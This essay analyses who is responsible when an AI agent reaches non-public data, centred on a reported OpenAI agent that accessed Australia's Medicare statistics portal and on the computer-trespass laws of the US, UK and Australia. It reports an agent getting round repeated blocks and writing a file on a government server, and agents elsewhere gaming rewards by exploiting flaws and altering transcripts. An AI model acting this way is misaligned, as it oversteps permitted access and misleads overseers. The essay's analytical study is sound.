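# Who is responsible when an AI agent reaches non-public data: the agent's goal, the user's prompt and the developer's configuration

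## The Medicare portal incident and three answers to who is responsible

In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI entered an Australian government statistics website and retrieved files that the government had not made public. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This agent was doing ordinary research into medical spending, and according to OpenAI, nobody had directed it to go where it went.

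Unlike a human intruder, an AI agent cannot pay a fine or stand trial, so the search for someone responsible has to turn to the people and companies around it. That search can start from the agent's goal, the instruction somebody gave it, or the way its developer built, equipped and connected it. These starting points can lead to different conclusions about the same incident.

The Medicare incident is a convenient case for testing the three answers. It was the first of its kind in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and its record is unusually full: a notice from OpenAI's security team, a prime minister's account, testimony before a parliamentary committee, and almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. It was also one of many, since by early October OpenAI had told more than 100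 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). At least five Australian sites were among them.

### What the agent reached

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, runs a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can create and download tables on Medicare benefits, pharmaceutical benefits, immunisation and similar subjects. The agency names researchers, journalists and the general public among the intended users, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). A 2015 archived version of the site offered counts, percentages and per-capita figures, but no records of individual people.

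Before entering the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate government body that compiles health statistics. Information Age, which built a timeline based on the tabled documents, puts the agent's entry into the portal between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. It was still Thursday 18 June in the United States, which is why many reports give the earlier date.

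Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese described an agent that was repeatedly blocked, tried alternatives and gained unauthorised access to other areas. "Didn't accept no for an answer, if you like," Albanese said. The phrase implies that the agent understood the refusal, as a person would. Whether an agent can do so is one of the harder questions in this subject.

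Public accounts of what the agent obtained became more specific over time. Albanese spoke of public and non-public files. OpenAI's first public statement, which Novaknown quotes, listed aggregate health statistics (totals for groups of people) and internal file names. The company's earlier notice to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, gave more detail. In passages quoted by Information Age, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had seen parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a file list, and managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". Program files and settings control how a website runs, and outsiders do not normally see them.

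For a while, the test file was the most contested detail. Albanese had told reporters, on the advice of Services Australia, that the agent wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown, writing the same day, treated this as the least supported part of the story, since OpenAI's public statement mentioned only statistics and file names. The notice settles the point, because in it OpenAI reported that the agent had written a file, though Albanese had spoken of files in the plural. The detail matters because writing alters a computer and reading does not, and it is harder to describe putting a file on someone else's server as looking up figures.

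In its notice, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. Albanese likewise said there was no evidence of any effect on individuals or of a broader compromise of the agency's network. Neither statement is a guarantee, because OpenAI was reporting on a review of its own agent, and Albanese spoke while a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency), was still going on. But company and government agree, and the portal's purpose is to publish non-sensitive statistics, so there is no strong reason to doubt them. Any case for responsibility therefore has to rest on the access itself rather than on harm to patients.

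### Prompt, configuration and evaluation run

A prompt is the instruction a user or tester gives an agent for a task. According to Albanese, OpenAI's research team used an internal model for "internet based research into public medicine spending". Information Age reported that the agent was researching medical spending. Both descriptions paraphrase the prompt without giving its exact wording. "Summarise the published figures" and "find the figures, whatever it takes" are both requests for research into medical spending, but most people would judge the person who typed the second one differently.

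The configuration is everything somebody settles before the task begins. It includes the training that shaped the model's behaviour, the safeguards that make it refuse or stop, the tools it can use, its credentials (passwords and similar keys), its network access, and any monitoring. OpenAI has said that in its own training and evaluation work it runs models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit both the code a model can execute and its power to affect anything outside. It also switches off internet access for some tasks. An agent that reached a server in Australia evidently had a different configuration, at least for network access.

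In an evaluation run, a developer or researcher sets an agent a task to measure what it does. In a training run, the results are also used to change the model. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported OpenAI's position that the Australian breaches occurred during the evaluation of an unreleased model, as it searched for answers. This differs slightly from Albanese's account, which could mean that researchers wanted to know about Australian health spending. If the run was an evaluation, quite possibly nobody wanted to know, and the question was there to test how the agent would handle it.

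### Who the parties were

Cases like this usually involve four roles. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its safeguards. The deployer runs an agent and gives it tools, credentials and network access. The user is the person whose request the agent carries out. The data holder is the organisation whose computer stores the data.

In commercial use these are often four different parties. Suppose an accounting firm rents a model from a developer, connects it to a browser and the firm's files, and lets its staff assign it tasks. An employee asks for a supplier's current prices, and the agent returns the supplier's confidential contracts. The employee can say the request was harmless. The firm expected the product to behave properly, and the developer never knew the supplier existed. Each has an argument against being responsible, and the supplier has to work out whom to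 complain to.

In this evaluation run, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, because it trained the model, ran the agent and had its own staff set the task. Services Australia was the data holder. The difference between Albanese's account and OpenAI's doesn't matter here, since a research team using an internal model is still OpenAI using its own model. The dispute in the Medicare case is therefore about what, if anything, OpenAI is responsible for, rather than which company to look at: a request, a set of engineering decisions, or the agent's conduct as if it were the company's own.

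Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings between its models and Australian government systems. But he could not say whether Anthropic's customers had used the models on such systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). When a customer deploys a model, the developer may not have the records it would need to find out what happened.

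Services Australia, which held the data, also had a part in the incident. It confirmed in September that its portal had a vulnerability. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested at the hearing that Australian organisations should put more effort into website safeguards. This is sensible advice for preventing future incidents, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for this one.

### The agent's goal

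An agent's goal here means the result its behaviour is directed at, as shown by its actions and recorded reasoning, and implies nothing about feelings or awareness. According to the public record, the agent's goal in June was to answer a question about medical spending. OpenAI found no sign of deletion or continuing access, which might have suggested sabotage or spying, and Kwon told the committee that the access had been accidental. If responsibility depends on the goal, the incident looks like research that went too far, and OpenAI's share of the blame is modest because neither its staff nor its software was trying to steal anything.

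That reading depends on describing the goal in its most general terms. An agent looking for a spending figure it cannot get may form a narrower goal along the way, such as opening a particular file. Information Age describes the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as an attempt to access non-public data. If that is right, the agent was already trying to reach restricted material before it came to Medicare. The agent also cannot be held to account, so this answer leaves nobody responsible unless there is a rule of attribution, which treats a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company. If such a rule attributed the agent's goal to OpenAI, the company would take on the narrower purpose as well as the innocent research purpose.

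### The prompt

Another way to assess the June incident is by what the person asked the AI to do, which, as far as anyone has reported, was mundane and lawful research. OpenAI has relied on this point. In the opening statement that Bot Mutiny reproduces, Kwon apologised because the models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to". The same idea is in the industry's term for such episodes, misalignment, which Information Age explains as a label for AI systems that take actions their human users did not intend.

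If responsibility follows the instruction, whoever wrote the prompt at OpenAI did nothing wrong, and neither did the company in its role as user. This view is attractive because people generally answer for what they ask others to do, and it would be strange to treat a question about health budgets as an order to enter a server. The exact wording of the prompt would then matter a great deal, including whether the user told the agent to keep to published sources or to stop when a site refused it. But an agent can do almost anything after a harmless prompt. The less a user specifies, the more the agent works out for itself, and the less of what it does was requested by anyone. Applied strictly to the Medicare case, this view clears the user but doesn't explain why the access happened.

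### The configuration

Before the task began, OpenAI decided which model to use, whether to connect it to the internet and how to monitor it. It chose an internal model that ran "without the typical safeguards seen in public models", according to Information Age. The agent was connected to the live internet, although OpenAI disables such connections for some tasks. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, which suggests that no monitor raised an effective alarm on the day of the incident. Kwon has since promised additional monitoring during the training of new models.

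Training may also have contributed, though the evidence is indirect. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI investigated why. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during one training run, agents increasingly found and exploited weak points in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some of them then received positive rewards, which make the rewarded behaviour more likely to recur. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and got full credit. The Medicare agent similarly found another route when the expected one failed. But this finding concerns a different incident, and it would take evidence about the Medicare model's own training to show that it had learned the same habit.

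If the developer's configuration determines who is responsible, OpenAI is responsible for the June incident, however innocent the prompt and however scholarly the goal. On this view, responsibility depends on decisions by people who probably never thought about Services Australia. The usual defence is that developers have to test models without their public safeguards, since otherwise they would learn only how the safeguards behave, and that punishing every surprise in testing would discourage testing. This defence has some merit, but it is stronger for a test in a sealed environment than for one on the open internet, where the organisations the model reaches have not agreed to take part.

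All three answers assume that the agent accessed something it had no right to access. Albanese called the access unauthorised, but in October the government was still considering whether the access had broken any Australian law. On a website open to the public, it is not easy to tell permitted access from forbidden access.

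## What makes access to data unauthorised

Authorisation is permission to enter a computer, or part of it, from someone entitled to give that permission. On a public website, this permission is implicit. Services Australia offered its Medicare tables to everyone through what Novaknown describes as an anonymous reporting tool, so anyone who downloaded one had permission without contacting the agency. OpenAI's agent took some of those public files, but the complaint is only about the internal program files it reached on the same server and the test file it wrote there. A single visit can include both authorised and unauthorised acts, so a court would have to consider each act separately.

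### Secret, locked, forbidden and exposed data

News reports tend to call whatever an intruder takes "private" or "restricted". Those words can describe four quite different situations.

Data is secret if its holder wants only certain people to know it, even if nothing on the computer reflects that wish. Data is behind an access barrier if a technical measure, such as a login, keeps some people or programs out. The holder's terms, such as a website's conditions of use or a workplace policy, can also forbid people to take data that they are technically able to open. An error can expose data that the holder meant to keep private.

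One file can be in several of these situations at once. If someone accidentally posts a payroll spreadsheet on an open web page, the spreadsheet is secret and exposed, and the staff handbook probably forbids colleagues from reading it, but no barrier protects it. A subscriber-only newspaper article is behind a login, but thousands of people have read it.

A flaw in the site exposed the non-public Medicare program files, though an ordinary visitor to the portal would not have come across them. Accounts differ on whether they were also behind a barrier. *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the agent bypassed access controls, which fits Albanese's description of repeated blocks. OpenAI's notice, quoted by Information Age, said the agent got in through the public interface "without a private account or password".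 Both can be true, because a website can block requests without requiring a login.

Accounts also differ on how secret the data was. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* conflicts with the notice, in which OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. If iTnews is right, some of the data was secret in the strictest sense, because credentials such as passwords stop protecting anything once strangers have them.

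### Who can give permission

Section 17 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has the clearest definition. A person's access is unauthorised if they have no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does. Permission therefore comes from whoever controls access, usually the data holder or staff acting for it, and covers only a particular kind of access. A clerk who is allowed to look up records does not necessarily have the right to let others look them up, and a member of the public who is allowed to read a website does not have permission to edit it.

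Sometimes the law authorises access. Under Australia's Criminal Code, for example, a person acting under a warrant counts as entitled to the access, even if the data holder objects.

Neither OpenAI nor anyone using its agent could authorise entry to Services Australia's server. A user who asks an agent to research medical spending can give it only the authority they have themselves, and this user had no more authority over the server than any other member of the public. The position is more complicated when a user has an account with the data holder and sends an agent to use it, as in the US cases Facebook v. Power Ventures and Amazon v. Perplexity.

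Most permission is implied, online and elsewhere. Orin Kerr (2016) points out in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that trespass statutes hardly explain what they forbid. In New York, a trespasser is someone who enters premises "unlawfully", which the statute defines only as entering without licence or privilege. This rarely causes difficulty, because people know that a flower shop is open to strangers on a weekday afternoon and a private house isn't. People have fewer shared understandings about access to computers, so courts have had to look for a test for authorisation.

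### Barriers and broken terms

American courts have argued about this more than most because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access, does not define "without authorization". It does define "exceeds authorized access", but the definition is circular because it refers to what a person is "not entitled" to obtain. Kerr collected seven federal cases that depended on whether access was authorised. In one, a ticket buyer used software to get round a limit on bulk purchases, and in another, a former employee's old way into the network still worked. He thought either side could make a plausible argument in each case, since the access was unwanted in one sense and allowed in another.

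Under a code-based test, access is unauthorised if the visitor gets past a technical barrier. Kerr once favoured a version of this test, in which the wrong was tricking a computer into "giving the user greater privileges" than its code was meant to allow. The test is attractive because a barrier is a fact about the computer, which a visitor can usually notice and a court can examine. But almost everything on a website is code, including an unadvertised address and a message asking frequent readers to subscribe, and each of these keeps some people out for a while. Kerr eventually dropped his version as too vague, and admitted that working out when someone had circumvented such a restriction "proved harder than I predicted".

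Under a contract-based test, access is unauthorised if it breaks the holder's terms. This respects the holder's wishes and requires only a paragraph of text, but that ease is also a problem because the terms can be arbitrary. Kerr imagines a public website that bars left-handed people who enjoy opera, and doubts that a left-handed opera lover deserves jail for visiting it. Hardly anyone reads terms, either. Jens Grossklags and Nathan Good, whose research Kerr cites, found that 1.4 per cent of users read software licence agreements in full, even though they had to accept them expressly.

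The US government relied on the contract-based test when it charged Lori Drew under the CFAA over a MySpace profile in the name of an invented teenage boy, because MySpace's terms required truthful profiles. Kerr, who represented Drew, notes that the site's co-founder had lied about his age in the profile shown to every new user. If breaking terms made access criminal, company lawyers would in effect be writing criminal law, and most people would be breaking it. A company can still sue a visitor for breach of contract, which Kerr thinks is what terms are for.

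### Kerr's norms of trespass

Kerr proposed replacing both tests with one in which authorisation depends on trespass norms, meaning widely shared attitudes about what counts as an uninvited entry into someone else's private space. A court would identify the norm by considering the nature of the space, the permitted means of entry, and the context in which someone used those means.

Kerr's model is an early case, United States v. Morris (1991). In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread across the internet by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. Many of the computers it entered were connected to one another, but each was open only to people with accounts. An appeals court upheld his conviction, partly because he had not used the flawed software in any way related to its intended function. Kerr compares this to climbing in through an open window.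 He compares guessing a password to picking a lock, because a key counts as permission only if it came, directly or indirectly, from the owner.

Kerr applies the same steps to the web, starting from the fact that a web server by default answers everyone who sends it a request. He compares a website owner to a trader at a public fair, who cannot complain that passers-by look at the goods. In his view, terms of use, hidden addresses, limits on free articles and blocks on particular network addresses are only "speed bumps" that slow visitors down without making the space private. Kerr argues that visitors trespass when they get round an authentication gate, which requires them to prove they are particular people with a right to enter, usually with a username and password.

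This lets ordinary users see which access is unauthorised and gives data holders an easy way to set that limit. Because the penalty may be prison, Kerr would also rather leave some annoying behaviour to contract law than expose curious readers to arrest.

Kerr bases his theory on norms, but he accepts that attitudes to computer trespass are unsettled, and asks judges to choose the best rule for now and let norms develop around it. The authentication gate is therefore a proposal about what people ought to regard as trespass rather than a description of existing norms. A website operator whose servers are strained by automated traffic could reasonably propose a stricter rule.

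In *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, Sacharoff, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that courts and scholars should stop concentrating on how to define "without authorization" and look instead at the defendant's state of mind. That would spare many people who gain access by accident. But a person can only know that access is unauthorised if there is already a fact about whether it is.

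### Van Buren and the gates

The US Supreme Court first examined the CFAA closely in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. According to Lexplug's *Van Buren v. United States*, a man in an FBI sting offered police officer Nathan Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a state law enforcement database, supposedly to make sure that a woman was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid credentials, but his department allowed such searches only for law enforcement purposes.

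The Court ruled by six votes to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorised access, even though he had broken the rules. The holding, set out in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), is that a person exceeds authorised access by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining information from areas of it, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to that person. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so searching it for a bad reason did not exceed his authorised access.

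Much of the argument was about the word "so" in the statute, which refers to information that a person is not entitled "so" to obtain. According to Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, the majority took "so" to mean through the access the person had been granted. The government and the dissenting justices thought an officer could not be "so" entitled if the rules prohibited him from getting that particular information. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, called the right approach "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it.

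The majority also warned that if every breach of a computer-use policy is a crime, then "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. According to Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, the Court firmly rejected the reading that the Department of Justice had pressed in recent years.

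The decision leaves a large gap because the Court did not explain what a gate is. Akin Gump notes that the opinion doesn't settle how a wrongdoer has to get round one. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical limits count or whether a contract or policy can close a gate too. Suppose an employer forbids staff to open the salaries folder but doesn't lock it. After Van Buren, that rule might make opening the folder a crime, but a rule that only forbade opening it for gossip could not.

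The Court's objection to the government's approach is a good reason to prefer the technical reading. Under that approach, the Court said, guilt would depend on whether an employer had phrased its policy as a restriction on use or on access. Guilt will still depend on that phrasing if written policies can make access unauthorised.

The image of the gate also cannot be taken quite literally, because if authorisation depended only on whether a person could get into an area, every successful intruder would be authorised. The gate has to mean a limit that the data holder set, and a court still has to decide which limits count when the software fails to enforce them.

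### Public profiles and unadvertised addresses

Van Buren had a password, but many disputes about automated access concern pages that don't need one. The leading case is hiQ v. LinkedIn. LinkedIn, a professional networking site, let anyone view its members' public profiles. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, copied them with automated programs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In September 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that copying the profiles against LinkedIn's express wishes likely did not violate the CFAA, because no password or similar mechanism protected them.

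The court wrote "likely" because it was ruling on a temporary order, not the whole dispute. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after Van Buren, and it reached the same view in 2022. But hiQ did not win in the end. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the litigation also affirmed a platform's right to block automated access that its terms prohibit. The outcome is close to what Kerr recommended, which was that criminal law should protect data behind a login and contract law should deal with breaches of terms.

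LinkedIn meant people to see the profiles, but in United States v. Auernheimer, the telecommunications company AT&T did not expect outsiders to find the web pages where it had stored customers' email addresses. The pages had long, unadvertised web addresses but no login. Andrew Auernheimer and another man used an automated program to collect more than 100,000 of the email addresses, and Auernheimer was convicted under the CFAA.

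In 2014 the appeals court threw out Auernheimer's conviction because New Jersey was the wrong venue for the trial. Neither the men nor the AT&T servers had been there. The judges did not decide whether the access was authorised, so the case is not a precedent for or against people who find unprotected pages.

Kerr thinks the court should have found the access authorised. He argues that publishing something on the web means accepting that somebody may find it, even if its address is hard to guess. He also sees no workable way to separate easy addresses from difficult ones, because an address that looks impossible for a person to guess may be easy for a computer. AT&T did not respond when the probation office asked it to detail its losses before sentencing, which suggests that it did not feel strongly about the matter.

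Kerr's theory is hardest to accept where it treats two long numbers differently. After a user logs in, a website typically stores a long number in the user's browser so that the person need not log in again. Kerr regards this number as an authentication gate and a stranger's use of it as trespass, because it acts as a temporary password. He regards a long number in a web address as only a speed bump, even when, as with AT&T, the page shows someone's email address. He explains that the stored number belongs to an account that a particular person opened, but concedes that such distinctions can be "technologically arbitrary".

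### Three statutes compared

The three national laws treat unauthorised access differently. Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorisation. Kerr thinks both phrases describe the same kind of trespass, the first by outsiders and the second by people who already have some access. Neither phrase mentions a password or any other barrier, so American courts have had to consider whether access must bypass one to be unauthorised.

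Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to "any program or data held in any computer". The program or data does not have to be protected by a barrier. Under section 17, securing access includes altering, copying or using a program or data, or having it displayed. The offence is complete before anyone gains access, because it depends on the access the person intends to secure.

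The *Cybercrime Act 2001* added Australia's offences to the national Criminal Code. Under section 476.2, access is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. The section expressly provides that an ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorised, a point that divided the US Supreme Court six to three. Under the same section, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", which could matter a good deal when a machine carries out the access.

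Section 478.1 limits the offence to restricted data, meaning data held in a computer and protected by "an access control system associated with a function of the computer". The offence appears under the heading "Hacking password protected data" in the Parliament of Australia's cybercrime report, *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*. However, the definition of restricted data doesn't mention passwords and seems broad enough to cover other controls.

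| Law | Conduct it covers | What makes access unauthorised | Is a barrier required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information without authorisation or by exceeding it | Largely undefined; entry to areas that are off limits, after Van Buren | Unsettled |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act 1990, sections 1 and 17 | Causing a computer to perform a function in order to reach any program or data | No right to control that kind of access, and no consent from someone who has it | No |
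| Australia: Criminal Code, sections 476.2 and 478.1 | Causing access to, or modification of, restricted data | No entitlement to cause it | Yes, an access control system |

Each offence also has a fault element, the state of mind a prosecutor must prove, so access can be unauthorised without anyone committing a crime.

Under the British wording, a failed attempt like the agent's earlier one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare could be enough for an offence, if someone had the necessary intent and knowledge. Section 478.1, by contrast, requires actual access or modification.

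### The Medicare portal under each test

Access to the published tables was authorised under every test, except possibly a contract-based one if the portal's terms prohibited automated access. The tables had no login, and the holder wanted people to download them.

The tests give different answers for the program files. Under the contract-based test, the answer depends on the portal's terms and whether they bound a visitor who never opened an account. American courts have been reluctant to apply terms to such visitors. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), which Pattison and colleagues cite, a federal court allowed a company to copy public data while logged out. It would also be odd if access to a government server's internal files were permitted just because no written term forbade it.

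A code-based test gives a more useful answer, though not a simple one. The public interface had no access control for the agent to bypass. But the server ordinarily gave visitors reports and not its program files, and the agent got it to do something else. Under Kerr's old formulation, this looks like tricking a computer into granting greater privileges. OpenAI could reply that the formulation requires a barrier, and that an access control someone forgot to add is not one. That reply would be stronger if the files had just been at an unadvertised address, as AT&T's pages were. Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, which suggests that the site was not working as its designers intended.

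Kerr's present theory can give either result, depending on which part one applies. Read strictly, his rule is that access to a website is authorised unless it bypasses an authentication gate, and the agent met none at the public interface. But he also treats exploiting a security flaw as trespass, even when the website is open to the public. His example is a server that mistakenly carries out a visitor's commands instead of returning a page, giving the visitor access to a private database. He considers this access unauthorised because, like that of Morris's program, it is contrary to the software's intended function.

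That example is so similar to the Medicare incident that, on Kerr's view, the access was probably unauthorised. The two parts of the theory also fit together better than they first appear to, because Services Australia's staff presumably had to log in to work on the portal's program files, so the agent bypassed an authentication gate that the public never sees.

Under the gates-up-or-down approach, the program files look like one of the Supreme Court's off-limits areas. But the Court did not say what makes an area off limits, so a defence lawyer could argue that an area is not off limits if its gate was never shut. That argument is harder to make under the British formula. Services Australia had consented to the public reading its statistics, but there is no sign that it consented to the public reading its program files, which is a different kind of access.

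Australian law is the one that matters here, and it is harder to apply. The agent was surely not entitled to read the program files, so section 476.2 poses little difficulty. It is less clear whether those files were restricted data. They probably were if an "access control system" includes any software that determines which files a visitor may read, but they may not have been if the term means something like a login, at least by the route the agent used. The broader reading fits the text better. Even so, a prosecutor would need evidence that the server had such a system, and the public accounts of the incident don't describe how the server was set up.

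Writing the test file to the server looks like modification, because the Code defines modification to include "an addition to the data". But section 478.1 covers modification of restricted data, and adding a new file does not necessarily change any restricted data already on the computer. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie named the restricted-data offence as a relevant example, but could not say whether anyone had committed it.

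### Blocks aimed at bots

A password keeps out people who have no right to the data, whereas a block on bots, or automated visitors, restricts how people visit. A site may allow someone to read a page by hand but not to send a program to read it, so a program that gets past the block may obtain only data that its user could have read anyway.

Some of these measures barely restrict access. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that the owner would like automated visitors to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and nothing happens to a program that ignores it. Other measures do block access. A site may block network addresses that send too many requests, or present a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and difficult for software.

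Kerr considers the CAPTCHA a close case because, like a password gate, it makes the visitor enter a code. He ends up calling it a speed bump because the site shows everyone the code. He also argues that a bot's request is ultimately a request from a person, who could have typed in the answer by hand.

Not all judges agree with Kerr about blocks on network addresses. The company 3Taps copied advertisements from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, but 3Taps carried on from other addresses. In 2013 Judge Charles Breyer ruled that this access was unauthorised under the CFAA. He wrote that a block might be imperfect, but it was "a real barrier" and a clear signal that the visitor was no longer welcome. Kerr replied that Breyer was wrong, because people's network addresses change all the time and getting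 round such a block is no worse than craning your neck to see past someone standing in the way.

The hiQ decision, from the appeals court above Breyer's, is hard to reconcile with his ruling. But Breyer had a point that a company that receives a letter and then a block cannot say it thought it was welcome. It is strange that a theory based on shared understandings gives so little weight to a refusal everyone involved understood.

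AI agents make the classification harder. Pattison and colleagues complain that websites treat agents acting for a particular user like malicious bots. They argue that if a user is entitled to a service, an agent acting for that user should ordinarily have the same access, and websites should restrict it only to prevent concrete harms. They write from the consumer's side, and one of them works for an AI company. Websites also have legitimate reasons for keeping agents out, including the cost of the traffic. Still, the argument shows why a bot block is weaker evidence than a password that data is closed to a visitor. The block may be meant to keep data from outsiders or only to keep a server from being overwhelmed, and the visitor may not be able to tell which.

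Albanese said that the agent was repeatedly blocked, but did not say how. If the portal blocked it for being automated, Kerr would see a speed bump and Breyer might see a withdrawal of permission, at least for the public tables. The distinction matters less for the program files, because Kerr's defence of bots depends on a person being able to obtain the same thing by hand, and no one using the Medicare portal as intended could have opened its program files.

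## The difference between stumbling on restricted data and going round a block

Unauthorised access can be an honest mistake. Someone who follows a search result to another company's payroll has no right to read it, but may realise this only after opening the file. Someone who is refused access and then looks for another way in can't claim to have made the same mistake. Few people would judge the two alike, even though neither was authorised.

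### Four grades of conduct

An AI agent on an ordinary task can behave in either way, or somewhere in between. Four grades cover most cases:

1. Stumbling: the agent retrieves exposed data, and nothing it meets on the way indicates that the data is restricted.
2. Stopping: the agent meets a sign or an access barrier, and it stops or asks the user what to do.
3. Going round: the agent recognises the barrier and finds another way in.
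4. Hiding: the agent goes round the barrier and also conceals what it did.

Here, an agent "recognises" a refusal if its recorded reasoning or its behaviour distinguishes the refusal from an ordinary fault. For example, the agent might write that a page is for staff only.

Suppose a journalist asks an agent how much the public hospitals in one region spent last year. The regional health authority has published figures for earlier years, but last year's total is in a spreadsheet it has not released.

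In the mildest version, someone at the authority has saved the spreadsheet in a public folder by mistake. The agent finds it with a web search, copies the total and gives the journalist a link. The agent has stumbled on the data, since the file looks like every other file in the folder and a careful human researcher would probably have used it too.

Now suppose the first line of the spreadsheet is "Draft, not for release". The agent closes the file, tells the journalist that last year's figure does not seem to be public yet, and offers the previous year's. It still counts as having stopped, even though it opened a non-public file, because it had to open the file to read the warning. If it had read the warning and quoted the total anyway, it would have gone round a block, because it would have ignored a clear refusal, even with no barrier to get past.

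In a worse version, the spreadsheet is behind a staff login. The agent notes in its log that the page is for employees, then tries one route after another until it reaches the file. It gives the journalist the total and explains where the figure came from. The agent has gone round the block, but its explanation still helps, because the journalist can decide not to publish and can warn the authority.

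An agent that hides what it did might take the same route but cite the authority's annual report, which does not contain the figure. The journalist then prints a leaked number believing it is official, and the authority is less likely to learn that its login failed to protect the figure.

The grades rank an agent's conduct, not the damage it causes. An agent that stumbles on patient records may do more harm than one that goes round a limit on how quickly visitors can download rainfall figures. The grades also do not establish intent, because whether going round a barrier amounts to intending unauthorised access is a separate legal question.

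### Evidence that tells the grades apart

Error messages are usually the first thing to look for. Web servers answer failed requests with standard codes: 404 means that the server could not find the page, 401 that it requires a login, and 403 that it refuses the request. An agent that receives a 403 has been refused in a form that any web software can read. But a 404 can mislead, because some sites return it for private pages so that strangers cannot tell the pages exist. An agent that treats this as a wrong address and tries another is not defying a refusal.

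Repeated attempts alone don't show that an agent is going round a block, since it may just be resending the same request to a slow server. Changes between attempts are better evidence than the number of attempts. If the agent keeps trying after a refusal, each time altering whatever the server rejected, that suggests it has worked out what the obstacle is.

The most direct evidence of whether an agent recognised a barrier is its recorded reasoning, the text the model writes between actions. A note that a file requires staff access, followed by a search for another route, would settle most arguments. The absence of such a note is weaker evidence, because the model may not have written everything down and the log itself may be unreliable. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had altered portions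 of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined.

What the agent did with the data also helps, mainly in distinguishing going round a block from hiding where the data came from. The hospital agent that names its source and the one that invents a source may have left identical traces on the authority's server. They can be told apart only by their answers to the journalist, which the authority never sees.

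### Where the Medicare access falls

On the public evidence, the Medicare agent went round a block. Albanese said it was repeatedly blocked and then tried alternatives. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent "reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks", but its entry relies on reports of the incident and so adds no independent confirmation. The test file is better evidence, because a search for spending figures does not require creating a file on the server and reading it back. Doing so looks like a check on how much control the agent had gained, and an agent that had merely come across an open folder would have had little reason to make that check.

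Kwon's description of the access as accidental seems to contradict this, and it contrasts with that of Albanese, who called it a "hack", as Novaknown reported. But the two men may have been talking about different things. "Accidental" describes what OpenAI's staff intended, while the four grades describe what the agent did. The access may well have been an accident in the sense that nobody at the company wanted it, even if the agent tried several routes until one worked.

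Several facts could still change the grade, starting with what kind of blocks the agent met. If the portal was rejecting badly formed requests, or slowing the agent down because it sent too many, the agent may have treated the responses as faults to correct. If the portal refused access to particular files, that explanation is much harder to defend. The published accounts do not settle this because they describe the agent's actions rather than its recorded reasoning.

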